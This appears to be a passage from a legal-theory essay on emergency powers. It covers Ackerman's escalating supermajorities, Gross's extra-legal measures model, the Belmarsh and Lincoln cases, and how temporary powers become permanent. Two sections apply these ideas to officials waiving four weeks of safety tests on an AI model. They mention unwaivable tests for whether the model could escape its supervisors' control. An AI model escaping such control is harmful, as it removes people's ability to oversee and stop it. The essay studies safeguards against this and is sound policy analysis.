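A modern country would hardly want to replace its elected leader during a crisis, so Ackerman proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" instead. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions require 60 percent for the next two months, 70 percent for the following two, and 80 percent each time after that.

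Suppose that terrorists attack on January 1, that the legislature has 100 members and is in session, and that a majority vote is good for two months. The votes might go like this:

| Date | Votes needed | Votes for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | None | The executive acts alone | Powers last until January 8 |
| January 8 | 51 | 99 to 1 | Powers last until March 8 |
| March 8 | 60 | 88 to 12 | Powers last until May 8 |
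| May 8 | 70 | 81 to 19 | Powers last until July 8 |
| July 8 | 80 | 79 to 21 | The emergency ends |

The vote to extend the emergency fails in July, although almost four fifths of the members still support it. The threshold for declaring a new emergency then falls at the same pace at which it rose. It stays at 80 votes for two months, drops to 70 in September and 60 in November, and returns to a simple majority in January. The government therefore cannot simply declare the same emergency again the next morning.

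Ackerman expects the rule to change behaviour well before the final vote. A legislator who cares about civil liberties can vote yes in the first weeks, when one vote won't change the result, which makes it politically easier to vote no later. The president will soon need the opposition's votes, and so has a reason to use the powers carefully. But the president also has more reason to hide mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish its report.

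Blocking an extension at the top step would take 88 of the 435 House members. The House passed the USA PATRIOT Act with 84 percent of the vote, so even that step would not have stopped it. But Ackerman notes that over that Congress as a whole, 115 representatives voted as the American Civil Liberties Union wanted on 80 percent of the issues it scored. The plan could therefore work if fear fades over six months, but would probably fail if the attacks continued. Ackerman admits this, and does not expect clever design to restrain a government that faces years of constant violence.

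South Africa already has a simple version. Its parliament can approve an emergency by a simple majority for up to 21 days and extend it once by the same majority for up to three months. Every later extension needs a 60 percent majority. But when Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats, so one party could have prolonged an emergency indefinitely. Poland makes the opposite mistake. It allows 90 days and a single extension of 60 days, even if the crisis lasts longer. Ackerman thinks such a gap between law and reality encourages officials to break the law.

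The exact percentages are not essential. A shorter version in The American Prospect states that its author has "no stake in these particular details".

Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects that Ackerman's plan has a moral blind spot. He begins with the preventive detention campaign that Attorney General John Ashcroft announced after September 11. Ackerman's plan would let the government hold people without the evidence it normally needs and compensate them afterwards. Rising majorities limit how long this goes on, but they do not make it fair to the person detained in the first week.

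### Bending with nothing to stop it

Gross reports that critics call accommodation unprincipled and say it excuses whatever the government wants. If danger justifies more power, then greater danger justifies still more, and the model itself sets no limit on how far this can go.

Article 122 in the European Union's treaties shows how widely a vague power can be used. It lets the member states' governments, acting in the Council on a proposal from the Commission, take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" or help a country in serious difficulty, without a vote in the European Parliament. According to Kukavica, the EU has used it for a rescue fund in the debt crisis of 2010, job support in the pandemic, energy price controls after Russia invaded Ukraine, and recently loans for weapons. Each use may have been sensible. In 2023 the Parliament proposed replacing the article with one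 that gave it full scrutiny of emergency measures, but the Council has not taken this up.

Dyzenhaus distinguishes two ways law can fail people in an emergency. In a legal black hole no law applies, because a statute exempts the executive from legal limits or shuts out the courts. The main American example is Guantánamo Bay, where the Bush administration held foreigners and claimed that federal courts had no jurisdiction. In a grey hole the law applies in form only. For instance, there may be a tribunal, but its procedures let it do little more than approve what the executive has decided.

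Dyzenhaus thinks a grey hole is a black hole in disguise, even though it gives a detainee a weak hearing rather than none. In his view it is not the lesser evil, because the disguise lets the government claim the legitimacy of governing by law. He therefore argues that judges should refuse to help create grey holes and should read real protections into the procedures the legislature has provided.

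The British detainees are hard to classify. They could take their cases to a tribunal with expertise in law, immigration and security, which Dyzenhaus regards as a serious attempt at a check. A security-cleared lawyer could see and challenge the secret evidence, but could not then discuss it with the detainee. Because the government considered the terrorist threat permanent, a detainee who lost had no prospect of release. Dyzenhaus calls that a black hole, despite the tribunal.

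Vermeule replies that such holes are unavoidable. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) draws on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and later Nazi who argued that no rule can specify an emergency in advance. American agencies must normally give notice of a new regulation and invite comments, but may skip this for "good cause". According to the summary in Criddle's *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (2010), Vermeule argues that courts apply vague standards such as "good cause" and "reasonableness" more loosely in a crisis, and he dismisses the hope of extending the rule of law to everything as a fantasy.

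This is partly a factual claim, and the evidence may not support it. A writer for Law & Liberty looked briefly at how agencies use the "good cause" exemption and found a pattern at odds with the idea of an emergency state. The writer would not call the exercise research, so it settles little, but someone could do a proper count.

Even if some holes are unavoidable, others may not be. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the detentions in the Belmarsh case, named after the prison. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but they objected that the government was locking up foreigners while leaving equally dangerous British citizens free. The detentions could therefore hardly be strictly necessary, as the derogation clause required. Parliament replaced them with restrictions on movement and contact that applied to citizens as well,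 so the ruling changed the government's policy without leaving it powerless.

Loevy, in *Emergencies in Public Law*, uses the Belmarsh case to argue that emergencies are often busy periods of lawmaking, in which many institutions contest what the government may do. This usefully corrects Schmitt's picture of a single ruler who decides everything. But those institutions may still all give way, and the Belmarsh detainees had spent up to three years in prison before they won.

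### Writing a waiver into the four-week test

Officials who want to use the untested AI model could take several routes that look lawful. They could decide that a trial with a few hundred engineers does not count as "use". They could ask the legislature to exempt this model, or argue that the head of government has inherent power over national defence. If the statute contains a waiver clause, they could invoke it. The waiver is the most open of these routes because the legislature has considered the problem beforehand.

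Loevy, following the political theorist Bernard Manin, lists four features that emergency mechanisms have historically shared: defined conditions, an authorized departure from the rules, a given jurisdiction and a time limit. A good waiver clause would need all of them. It might apply to one model at one company, and only if a named threat would probably arrive before the tests could finish. Wording like "unusual and extraordinary threat" would not be enough unless someone other than the president could decide whether a situation met it.

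The Roman rule about consuls suggests that neither the security officials who ask for the waiver nor the company should be able to grant it. The head of government could sign it, but only after the head of the testing agency had confirmed in writing which tests were unfinished and that nobody could complete them sooner.

Under Ackerman's timetable, the signature would be valid for one week, or two if the legislature was away, and a majority would then have to approve. But the rival will not be ahead for another two weeks, so a legislature in session could vote before anyone needed to act alone. The clause could require a vote first whenever there is at least a week's warning. Testing would continue while the model was in use, and the waiver would lapse after four weeks, or sooner if the model failed a test.

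The higher majorities would never apply to a single model, because the tests take less time than the first extension. If officials wanted a waiver for every new model, the clause could require them for repeated waivers, with 60 percent for a second within a few months, 70 percent for a third and 80 percent after that.

An oversight committee with an opposition majority could review the waiver if it saw the intelligence estimate itself and the test results so far. If it received only a summary and could not question the testers, the review would be a grey hole. A court could check whether the stated threat existed. Posner and Vermeule would probably want the judge to defer. The case for deference is reasonable on how close the rival is, but much weaker on whether the model is safe, because the testers are likely to know more about that than the security services.

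Just as some rights cannot be suspended even in an emergency, the statute could also list some tests that nobody may waive. The obvious candidates are tests for irreversible harm, such as whether the model would escape its supervisors' control or help someone make a biological weapon. Ackerman's plan can end a detention and compensate the detainee, but a vote to end the waiver after a week would not undo what the model had done, even if the model could still be switched off.

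## Extra-legal measures: officials break the law openly and ask for approval

Under Gross's extra-legal measures model, an official who breaks a rule has no legal permission to do so, however extreme the danger. This differs from a waiver clause, which makes the exception part of the law.

Gross bases the model on three claims: emergencies call for extraordinary responses, constitutional arguments have not greatly restrained governments in an emergency, and emergency measures will probably carry over into ordinary law after the crisis. The model depends mostly on the last claim, because if emergency laws reliably ended afterwards, a lawful exception would almost always be better than an illegal act.

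### From the unlawful act to the public's judgment

Gross explains the model through the case of a bomb in a shopping mall. The police are certain that the woman in their custody planted it, that thousands of people may die, and that she will reveal its location only under torture. Real police could hardly be certain of all this, but Gross leaves such doubts for the public to raise when it judges what the police did.

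The model has five stages:

1. The danger is extreme. Gross intends the model only for truly extraordinary occasions.
2. An official breaks the law for the public good. The ban on torture can remain absolute, so the police cannot claim that the law made an exception for them.
3. The official openly admits the act, admits that it was illegal, and gives reasons for it.
4. The public judges the act, either directly or through its representatives.
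5. The public either holds the official to account or ratifies the act.

An official who fails to win approval may have to resign, or may face impeachment, prosecution or a lawsuit from the victim. Forms of ratification include an indemnity statute, a pardon, re-election, a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges and a jury's refusal to convict. Re-election counts only if voters knew what they were approving. Gross gives the example of a president who authorizes torture and then wins by a substantial majority after a campaign in which torture was a major issue. If the public never decides, the official can still face the ordinary legal consequences.

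Necessity alone does not make an official's act lawful, and ratification may protect the official without making the act lawful. But Gross accepts that people can ratify an act by changing the law or even the constitution, so that what was illegal becomes legal. This concession is awkward because the model was supposed to leave the law unchanged. Gross answers that the law could not change this way without informed public participation.

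Society can sensibly demand that officials obey the law while hoping that they will break it when they must. Gross borrows this reasoning from Schauer, who pointed out that the people who impose a rule and the people subject to it can have different reasons. Even when it may be irrational or immoral for an official to obey in a particular case, society can have good reason to demand obedience and decide later whether to punish.

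### The obvious question and the tragic question

Gross separates two questions that an official faces in a crisis. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the answer is pragmatic: whatever does the greatest good for the greatest number of people. The "tragic question", a term from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is whether any option is free of serious moral wrong, and sometimes none is.

Gross thinks that the police may have chosen the best option in torturing a suspect and still have wronged her, whereas many people conclude that if torture was the best option, the police did nothing wrong. On Gross's view, citizens could agree that they would have done the same and still refuse to approve the torture, or they could approve it and compensate the suspect. The distinction matters in practice because an official who could settle the whole matter by pointing to a good result would have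 much less to fear from breaking the law.

Gross wants the public to approve or reject each illegal act explicitly, after it has happened. This differs from the view of the English philosopher John Locke, whose late seventeenth-century theory of prerogative is the model's main ancestor. Locke defined prerogative as "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". He argued that legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything, so the executive may act without legal authority and sometimes against the law. As Gross reads Locke, the people have tacitly agreed in advance to any such act that serves the public good, so a ruler who acts well owes them no further account. On this reading, if a ruler acts badly, the people's only remedy is to revolt.

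McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, thinks this reading of Locke is incomplete. Locke wrote that ordinary laws must sometimes give way to a "fundamental law of nature and government", so a ruler who used prerogative acted outside the statutes but was still bound by a higher law. The wording supports McCardle, but Locke named no judge on earth who could enforce that higher law. Gross's practical complaint therefore still stands, and McCardle also considers it illogical to leave the limit unenforceable.

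For the moral side of the model, Gross draws on the German sociologist Max Weber and the American philosopher Michael Walzer. Weber argued that a political leader must be ready to violate even fundamental principles for the good of the community, and may have to suffer the consequences. Walzer called this the problem of dirty hands. A private person of principle might refuse to torture the suspect. An immoral politician would order the torture and pretend to have done nothing wrong, while a moral politician would order it and admit that it was wrong.

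Neither Weber nor Walzer explains how such a politician could escape legal liability. Gross adds the missing procedure. The public must ratify the act, even if everyone agrees that it was the best one available.

### Jefferson, Little, Jackson and Lincoln

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1810 that good citizens have a duty to obey the written law, but a higher duty to save their country when it is in danger. He argued that a country lost through strict obedience to the law would lose the law along with everything else. According to Gross, Jefferson would justify an illegal act only if the occasion was extreme, the act advanced the good of the country, and the people approved it afterwards.

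Holding this view was consistent with opposing strong executive power. If a president can break the law in a real crisis and answer for it, nobody has to give presidents sweeping permanent powers in advance.

In 1803 Jefferson bought Louisiana from France, although he believed that the Constitution gave the federal government no power to acquire new territory. He wrote that the executive had "done an act beyond the Constitution" and that Congress must ratify the purchase and pay for it. He compared it to a guardian making a good but unauthorized deal for a child, who could disavow it on coming of age. But he wrote this in a private letter, so the public could not judge his admission. The purchase itself was public and Congress actively supported it, so he hid only his opinion that it was unconstitutional.

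A less famous case fits the model better. In 1807 the British warship *Leopard* attacked the American *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess, and Jefferson bought munitions with money Congress had not appropriated. He then told Congress and asked it to approve the spending, explaining that if he had waited, the country might have lost opportunities it could not recover.

The Supreme Court and Congress responded differently to the illegal seizure behind *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams ordered commanders to seize ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little helped capture a Danish ship, the *Flying Fish*, which was coming from a French port. The Court held unanimously that the president's order could not legalize what was otherwise "a plain trespass", and Little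 had to pay damages. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first been strongly inclined to excuse him. In 1807 Congress reimbursed Little for the damages, interest and charges.

This is good evidence that a country can condemn an act in court and then relieve the person who did it. It is a weaker precedent for the whole model, because Little obeyed an order that turned out to exceed the statute and never deliberately chose to break the law and admit it. Also, Little, the captain, initially had to pay, rather than the president who had given the order.

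General Andrew Jackson waited much longer for approval. In New Orleans in early 1815, he ignored a writ of habeas corpus from Judge Dominick Hall and then imprisoned the judge. Hall fined him $1,000 for contempt of court, which Jackson paid out of his own pocket. President James Madison refused to ratify what Jackson had done. Congress repaid the money with interest 29 years later, after Jackson had served two terms as president.

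The most disputed case is Lincoln's. Bunk's *The Making of Emergencies* describes how, in 1861, while Congress was out of session, Lincoln blockaded the southern coast, expanded the army and navy, spent money on arms and ammunition, and suspended habeas corpus. Gross finds support in Lincoln's own words for two readings of these acts.

On the extra-legal reading, Lincoln did what Jefferson had recommended. He told Congress in July 1861 that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public seemed to demand them and they were necessary. He said he trusted Congress to ratify them and believed he had done nothing that Congress could not have authorized. Congress ratified his measures on the armed forces and militia that August.

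On the other reading, Lincoln claimed that the Constitution already gave him emergency powers. In an 1864 letter he wrote that otherwise unconstitutional measures "might become lawful" if they were indispensable to preserving the Constitution by preserving the nation. On this view, an official does not need ratification. This reading is also more convenient for a president, who would rather claim to have acted lawfully than ask for forgiveness.

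McCardle proposes a third reading, in which Lincoln broke particular laws but stayed within an authority that came from his duty to preserve the constitutional order. This would explain why Lincoln could doubt that an act was "strictly legal" and still believe he was entitled to do it. McCardle's model requires judicial scrutiny, however, and McCardle concedes that Lincoln showed little regard for it.

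Lincoln's phrase "whether strictly legal or not" fits all three readings because it doesn't commit him to any of them. Under Gross's model, an official should say plainly that the act was illegal. Lincoln came closer to this than most presidents, but he didn't say it outright.

### How uncertainty deters

Under Gross's model, officials have to decide whether to break the law before they know if the public will approve. The public may disagree about the danger, value the broken rule more highly than the officials did, or judge badly.

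A simple calculation shows how this could hold them back, though the formula and the numbers are not Gross's. Let B be the benefit that the official expects from breaking the law, and C the cost that the official bears even if approval comes, such as damage to a reputation. Let r be the chance of ratification and S the sanction without it. The official acts if

B > C + (1 − r)S.

Suppose B is 10, C is 1 and S is 20. If the chance of ratification is 0.9, the expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and the official acts. If the chance is 0.4, the expected cost is 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 13, and the official does not act. With these numbers, the official acts only when the chance of ratification is above 0.55.

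Under accommodation, an official who uses a lawful emergency power faces no sanction, so any benefit above 1 is enough. Under business as usual, the benefit would have to exceed 21 if punishment were certain. Gross's model falls in between, and how much it restrains officials depends on r and S.

It also depends on whether the official judges the benefit correctly. If the real benefit is 2 but a frightened official thinks it is 10, the official will act when the expected cost is 3 and do more harm than good. The public may be frightened too, which would make ratification more likely just when officials most need restraining.

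Gross argues that the more important the broken rule, the less an official can count on approval. This is plausible when people can imagine themselves as the victim. But Gross also cites the law professor Henry Monaghan's warning that the political process will almost always support a popular president, even one who sacrifices an individual or an isolated minority. If Monaghan is right, having to seek approval deters officials least when the victims are individuals or isolated minorities, who most need the protection.

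The sanction may be small as well. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed people to sue federal officers personally for violating the Constitution, and Gross considers such suits the right kind of deterrent. But when Gross wrote, few of them succeeded, and the government almost always paid when they did. An official who expects the government to pay has little reason to fear damages. Gross defends the principle but admits that the practice may not work well.

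### Why admit it?

In a chapter of Kjaer and Olsen's *Critical Theories of Crisis in Europe* (2016), William Scheuerman objects that the model does too little to deter abuse and never explains why leaders would admit to breaking the law. The second objection seems the most damaging, because without an admission the public has nothing to judge.

In the same illustration, suppose that an official who keeps the act secret has a 10 percent chance of exposure, and that nobody will ratify it after a lie. The expected loss from hiding it is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. An official with a 40 percent chance of ratification would not act if they had to disclose it, but would expect to lose far less by acting secretly. Even if the sanction were twice as large for someone caught lying, the expected loss would rise only to 5. With the original sanction, acting secretly would stop being worthwhile only if the chance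 of exposure were above 45 percent.

Gross mentions in a footnote that officials could override the duty to be open just as they override the law. The best defense of the model is probably that a free press, independent courts and subordinates who talk make exposure likely. That may be true of a blockade or a land purchase, but less so of an interrogation.

Scheuerman also argues that the executive can change the political situation before anyone judges its actions. A president who breaks the law may close newspapers, restrain the opposition or use the police and army, and then ask for approval from a public that has heard only one side. Gross relies on judgment after the crisis because people will be calmer by then, but in Scheuerman's view they may also be less free.

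Scheuerman compares the official in Gross's model with civil disobedience of the kind Martin Luther King practised. Both the official and the protester break the law openly, give public reasons and accept the legal penalty. But protesters who broke a segregation law had to persuade the public to change it, and until then it still bound everyone. When a president breaks the law, state employees carry out the decision, by force if necessary, so a person can be detained illegally even if the law itself doesn't change.

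### Does lawbreaking spread?

Critics also worry about the example such officials set. In a 1928 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that "Crime is contagious" and that a government that breaks the law breeds contempt for it. Citizens may follow the government's example, and officials may claim that the emergency is continuing so they can keep acting illegally.

Gross replies that an official who says "I broke this rule" acknowledges that the rule exists and applies. People may lose more respect for the law if they see the government legalize whatever it wants to do. Justice Robert Jackson made a similar argument in his *Korematsu* dissent. A military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, he wrote, but a judicial opinion that justifies the order leaves behind a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon".

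The model also relieves judges of some pressure. They can read a right broadly without fearing that the ruling will leave the country defenceless, because officials can still act illegally in a real catastrophe. Justice Story took this approach in *The Apollon* (1824). He accepted that the executive may need to take summary measures that the law does not provide for, and expected the legislature to indemnify those responsible if the circumstances justified it. The court's only task was to decide whether anyone had broken the law and, if so, to compensate the injured party.

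Gross concedes that an illegal act may still set a political precedent, making the next one easier to defend. He cites Machiavelli, who warned that people who break constitutional rules for a good purpose make it possible for others to break them for a bad one. Locke repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes had always been the most dangerous to liberty. Openly breaking the law probably damages it less than interpreting it dishonestly, but may do more to weaken the habit of obeying it.

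Another objection to the model comes from Gross's own argument against the older ones, that emergencies and normal times cannot be kept apart. If that is true, lawlessness in an emergency should spread into normal times too. The extra-legal model may even depend on that separation more than its rivals do, because it expects ordinary law to stay intact while officials act outside it.

Gross accepts that the model assumes emergency measures can be kept apart from normal life, but argues that it relies on this assumption less in practice. If officials face serious consequences for breaking the law, they will do it rarely, and there will be fewer emergency measures to keep apart. This defence therefore also depends on the deterrent, and it fails if officials expect easy forgiveness or can keep the act secret.

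### What the public may approve

The model does not prevent the public from ratifying an atrocity. Gross considers adding limits, such as barring the public from ratifying violations of some fundamental rights or of minority protections, but notes that these would take the final decision away from the people and fit poorly with a model that is mainly about procedure. He instead follows the American judge Learned Hand, who thought that no constitution, law or court could save liberty once the people had given up on it.

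Hand was probably right about a people that has given up on liberty altogether, but it is less clear that his point settles the matter for a country that still values liberty and is badly frightened for a year. A fixed limit could help such a country, even if a determined majority would eventually get round it. International law does set one limit outside the model. Gross notes that it bans torture absolutely, so officials who use torture may face proceedings abroad even if their own public has forgiven them.

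The model also depends heavily on a country's institutions. The French liberal Benjamin Constant, a strong supporter of business as usual, accepted that a nation with an old and cherished constitution could suspend it for an instant in a great emergency, but he thought any suspension would destroy a new one. Ramraj (2011), in *Emergency Powers and Constitutional Theory*, uses East Timor, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to argue more broadly that theories relying on courts, legislative procedures or "the people" all assume stable institutions.

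Where institutions are stable, politics may restrain a government better than Gross's critics expect. Tushnet (2007) argues in *The Political Constitution of Emergency Powers* that political controls on emergency powers can sometimes be more effective than legal ones, and sometimes work sooner. This supports Gross's trust in political judgment. But a legislature can also exercise political control over lawful powers, so Tushnet's argument is not a reason to prefer illegal ones.

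### Staying inside the law

Dyzenhaus argues that governments should never act outside the law. He and Gross debated the question at a symposium in Singapore in 2004. According to Ramraj's *Preface*, their debate inspired the 2008 collection in which both men returned to the subject.

In *The compulsion of legality*, Dyzenhaus argues that anyone who gives up on governing through law in an emergency ends up in one of two bad positions. An "internal realist" keeps a veneer of legality over a political elite's exercise of power. An "external realist" accepts that law does not ultimately constrain the sovereign. Gross's model avoids the veneer but seems open to the criticism of external realism, since it lets officials act first and leaves their punishment to politics.

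Gross does not accept Carl Schmitt's conclusion that no norm applies in chaos. Under Gross's model, the law still applies to the official, who may go to prison for breaking it. *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility*, Gross's chapter in the same collection, opens with quotations that include an objection to this burden, which is that it would be so great that only extraordinary circumstances could induce anyone to act, and the answer, "of course yes, that's the point."

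This answers the charge of lawlessness only if officials actually bear the burden. Where a legislature forgives everyone in advance, or prosecutors never investigate, Dyzenhaus's description is more accurate. He proposes designing institutions that can review security decisions, such as the British tribunal for foreign terrorist suspects. Gross could reply that a government under enough pressure will ignore or weaken these institutions too, and the tribunal's record partly supports this.

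McCardle wants to keep the flexibility of Gross's model while staying within the law. One of his two main criticisms is that Gross assumes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. This seems only half fair, because Gross uses the greatest good to answer the obvious question but leaves room for other values in answering the tragic one.

McCardle's other criticism is that people the state has wronged need a final public ruling that it violated their rights. A victory in court is worth less if the legislature or the voters can later reverse the moral verdict. *Little v. Barreme* suggests a partial answer, because Congress repaid Little and let the victims keep their damages. A statute that stops victims from suing at all would be much harder to defend.

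In McCardle's alternative, a court decides whether the executive may go beyond the written law. The court asks whether the danger is imminent, whether a reasonable citizen could recognize it, and whether it threatens democratic society or the rights of a large number of people. The measure must be proportionate, and there must be no realistic alternative to it. The court then considers how badly the measure violates fundamental principles such as due process and the right to life, and whether the danger is serious enough to justify the violation.

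If the measure passes, a statute does not block it, but if it fails, fundamental principles forbid it even where no statute does. McCardle calls such measures "extra-positive", meaning outside the written law but inside the legal order.

In Gross's terms this is a form of accommodation, because the court finds the measure lawful. It gives victims a clearer ruling, but each approval can again become a precedent, the danger Justice Jackson compared to a loaded weapon. McCardle replies that citizens can argue about constitutional principles more easily than about technical law, and so will challenge bad rulings. He also argues that courts now defer to governments on security less than they did in the twentieth century. Both replies may be true, but a government in a hurry would still have to wait for a judge or act without knowing whether the court would approve.

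### Announcing the skipped tests

In the four-week case, the head of government could order the company to start using the AI model in the second week and announce that this breaks the testing statute. The head of government would also disclose which tests were unfinished, why officials thought they could not wait, and who had made the decision. The legislature, prosecutors and voters would then judge the decision. The statute would not change, so the next company would still have to complete four weeks of tests.

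The company would be in Captain Little's position. An unlawful order would not protect it, and its directors would have to decide whether to obey and hope for reimbursement. A company that skipped the tests on its own initiative, to beat a competitor, could hardly rely on Gross's argument, because he wrote about public officials acting for the public good.

A full announcement might reveal to the rival state what the AI model can do and how the intelligence service learned of the rival's progress. Officials would therefore have a respectable reason to delay, as well as a selfish one. They could give the legislature the full account at once and publish the withheld details on a fixed date. Promising to publish them "when the race is over" would be a poor substitute, because people may disagree about when that is.

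The decision would also be hard to judge fairly. The public would probably forgive even reckless officials if the untested model caused no trouble, but might punish a decision that had been reasonable at the time if the model caused serious damage. An inquiry would need to establish what the officials knew in the second week, including any warning signs in the tests that had already finished.

The deterrent has a further weakness here, because the possible harm from a dangerous AI model is far greater than the career, money and liberty an official can lose. Using the model early might also leave the country less safe than letting the rival lead for two weeks. If the model escaped its supervisors' control and did enough damage, the institutions that were supposed to judge the officials might no longer be able to do so.

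Jefferson could tell Congress in 1807 that it had not been in session when he needed the money, but officials could not use that excuse if their legislature was in session.

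## Whether emergency powers end when the emergency does

Accommodation does little lasting harm if special powers end with the emergency, because people lose some protection only temporarily. Gross expects the powers to stay, in which case each crisis leaves ordinary law a little harsher and the other two models look better.

### How temporary powers become permanent

Legislators often keep a temporary law in force by renewing it. The House of Commons rushed through the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974. Parliament re-enacted it in 1984 and made it permanent in 1989. Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922, which gave the government powers close to martial law, was meant to last one year. Legislators renewed it every year until 1928, extended it for five years and then made it permanent. Parliament replaced it with another emergency act in 1973.

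Gross also compares emergency powers to a medicine that a patient has taken for too long. In a new crisis, officials start from the powers they had in the last one, so measures that once seemed drastic now look like the minimum. The harsher measures they add make the old ones look moderate. The public's view of what is acceptable can also shift quickly. Before September 11, about 80 percent of Americans rejected racial profiling, and afterwards 60 percent supported it.

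Officials get used to the convenience of emergency powers and begin to use them for other things. President Nixon's government paid for the invasion of Cambodia partly under the Feed and Forage Act, an 1861 statute. The legal scholar Dermot Walsh found a regular sequence in Ireland. The legislature passes a special law against terrorists, and the police stretch it. Judges and the public accept this, and the police start using the same powers against ordinary criminals. Finally, the legislature writes what the police are already doing into ordinary criminal law, as Ireland did in 1984.

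Court rulings last too. The same constitutional limits on police searches apply to terrorism suspects and burglars, so a judge who loosens them in a terrorism case also loosens them for burglaries. A crisis can also create lasting institutions. The American presidency grew enormously during the Depression and the Second World War and did not return to its old size, and the war in Algeria led to France's Fifth Republic.

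Gross's most detailed example is the right to silence in Britain. On August 20, 1988, a bomb killed eight soldiers on a military bus in County Tyrone. The government's response included an order allowing courts in Northern Ireland to hold a suspect's silence against him. The order covered every criminal suspect there, although ministers talked about terrorists, and it became part of the ordinary criminal law. In 1994 Parliament copied it almost word for word for England and Wales. People who had not objected in 1988 found it hard to argue that the right was sacred once the change affected them.

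This is a good example, but it may not show that the bombing caused the change. British politicians had complained since the early 1970s that professional criminals abused the right to silence. Some may have wanted to restrict it all along, and the emergency gave them the chance. The restriction still outlived its justification, but an ordinary crime wave might have produced the same law a few years later.

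### Israel since 1948

Israel declared a state of emergency in May 1948, a few days after its founding, as a temporary measure for the War of Independence. The emergency remained in force after the war ended in 1949.

Some of the powers are even older. In 1945 Britain, which then governed Palestine, issued the Defence (Emergency) Regulations, mainly against Jewish insurgents. They covered arrests, censorship, road closures and house demolitions. An assembly of Jewish lawyers condemned them in 1946 as a grave danger to life and freedom. Israel took them into its own law in 1948. According to *The Fluid Jurisprudence of Israel's Emergency Powers* (2012), the attorney general agreed that they were despicable, given their history, but said there was no time to write anything better.

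In 1951 the opposition leader Menachem Begin called the regulations Nazi, tyrannical and immoral. His party came to power in 1977. In 1979 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, replaced two of the regulations' 162 sections, on detention and deportation, in the most significant reform since 1948. Begin had strong reasons to repeal the regulations, but his government kept nearly all of them on the grounds that a state under siege could not give up special measures.

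Israeli ministers can also issue emergency regulations, which can override ordinary statutes. From the 1950s to the early 1970s they did so rarely and mostly for security. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War they began using the power almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. One scholar who studied the labour cases found that ministers had often ordered strikers back to work when nothing was especially urgent, or when milder means were available. He thought the power had a "narcotic effect" on officials, who no longer had to negotiate.

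This is weaker evidence that emergency powers become permanent if the emergency never ended. Israel has fought several wars and suffered many terrorist attacks since 1948, so a defender of accommodation can say that the powers lasted because the danger did. That is a reasonable explanation for detention, but it does not explain the strikes.

Ending the emergency would also leave the British regulations in force, because they have no time limit and apply whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. *The Fluid Jurisprudence of Israel's Emergency Powers* presents this overlap as a tool of government that lets officials move to another power when one reaches its limit, and so discriminate against Palestinians while appearing to govern by law. The article deliberately does not ask whether any particular measure was necessary for security, so it gives better evidence that the overlap is useful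 to officials than that they planned it.

### Counting American emergencies

By the early 1970s the United States had four national emergencies in force. President Roosevelt had declared one in 1933 to close the banks, which had long since reopened. The others concerned the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970, and currency and trade in 1971. In 1973 a special Senate committee reported that these declarations made at least 470 emergency statutes available to the president.

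Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended most of the powers that rested on those four declarations. The act also made every new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. This is one of the clearest cases of a legislature taking emergency powers back, though Congress took four decades to do it.

In November 1979 President Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran, and the United States has been in some state of emergency ever since (Little, 2025). Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but President Reagan and every president after him have renewed the emergency each year.

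The number of national emergencies in force has grown. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 in effect in February 2019 and 21 that had ended (Aftergood 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*). Little puts the number at around 40 when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Preamble's newsletter *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, from his second term, gives a higher figure in its title, and the number now is probably close to 50. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that President Bush had declared after the September 11 attacks, the 25th year in a row that a president had done so (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

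These totals make permanence look more common than it is, because they leave out the emergencies that ended. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, includes them. Presidents declared 33 emergencies between November 1979 and September 14, 2001. Of these, 23 have ended and presidents still renew nine. The remaining one, from 1980, seems to have been forgotten, since no president appears to have renewed or ended it.

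Most of the older emergencies ended, including those over Nicaragua, South Africa and Panama. But at least five of the 23 ended only because a president replaced them with a new emergency on the same subject. Six of the 33 are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Presidents declared these to keep the export control rules in force after Congress let the statute lapse. The latest, from August 2001, is still in force.

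A long emergency also doesn't necessarily affect people at home much. Seven of the nine still in force rest at least partly on IEEPA, the 1977 act on economic threats from abroad, and most of those seven impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. Congress could have written a permanent sanctions law instead, and most Americans would not have noticed the difference. Gross is right that the exceptional has become normal here, but the number of declarations doesn't show whether this has done the damage he fears.

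### The dispute over the ratchet

According to the ratchet theory, executive power rises in each emergency and never falls all the way back. Posner and Vermeule reject the theory mainly because nobody has explained what lets power rise but stops it from falling back. If officials can persuade a frightened public to give them powers, their opponents should be able to persuade the public to take those powers away once it is calm.

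Posner and Vermeule also doubt that people would keep agreeing to emergency powers if each grant were permanent, because the public would have to make the same mistake in every crisis. They suggest that long-term changes in technology and population could explain the growth of executive power, which might have happened without any emergencies. Individual rights have expanded over the same period, which a theory of steadily shrinking liberty does not predict. Posner and Vermeule also reject the optimistic version of the ratchet, in which emergencies increase liberty.

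Gross's mechanisms are a partial reply. Habit explains why officials want to keep a power, and precedent explains why lawyers can keep defending it, but neither explains why opponents fail to remove it once the danger has passed.

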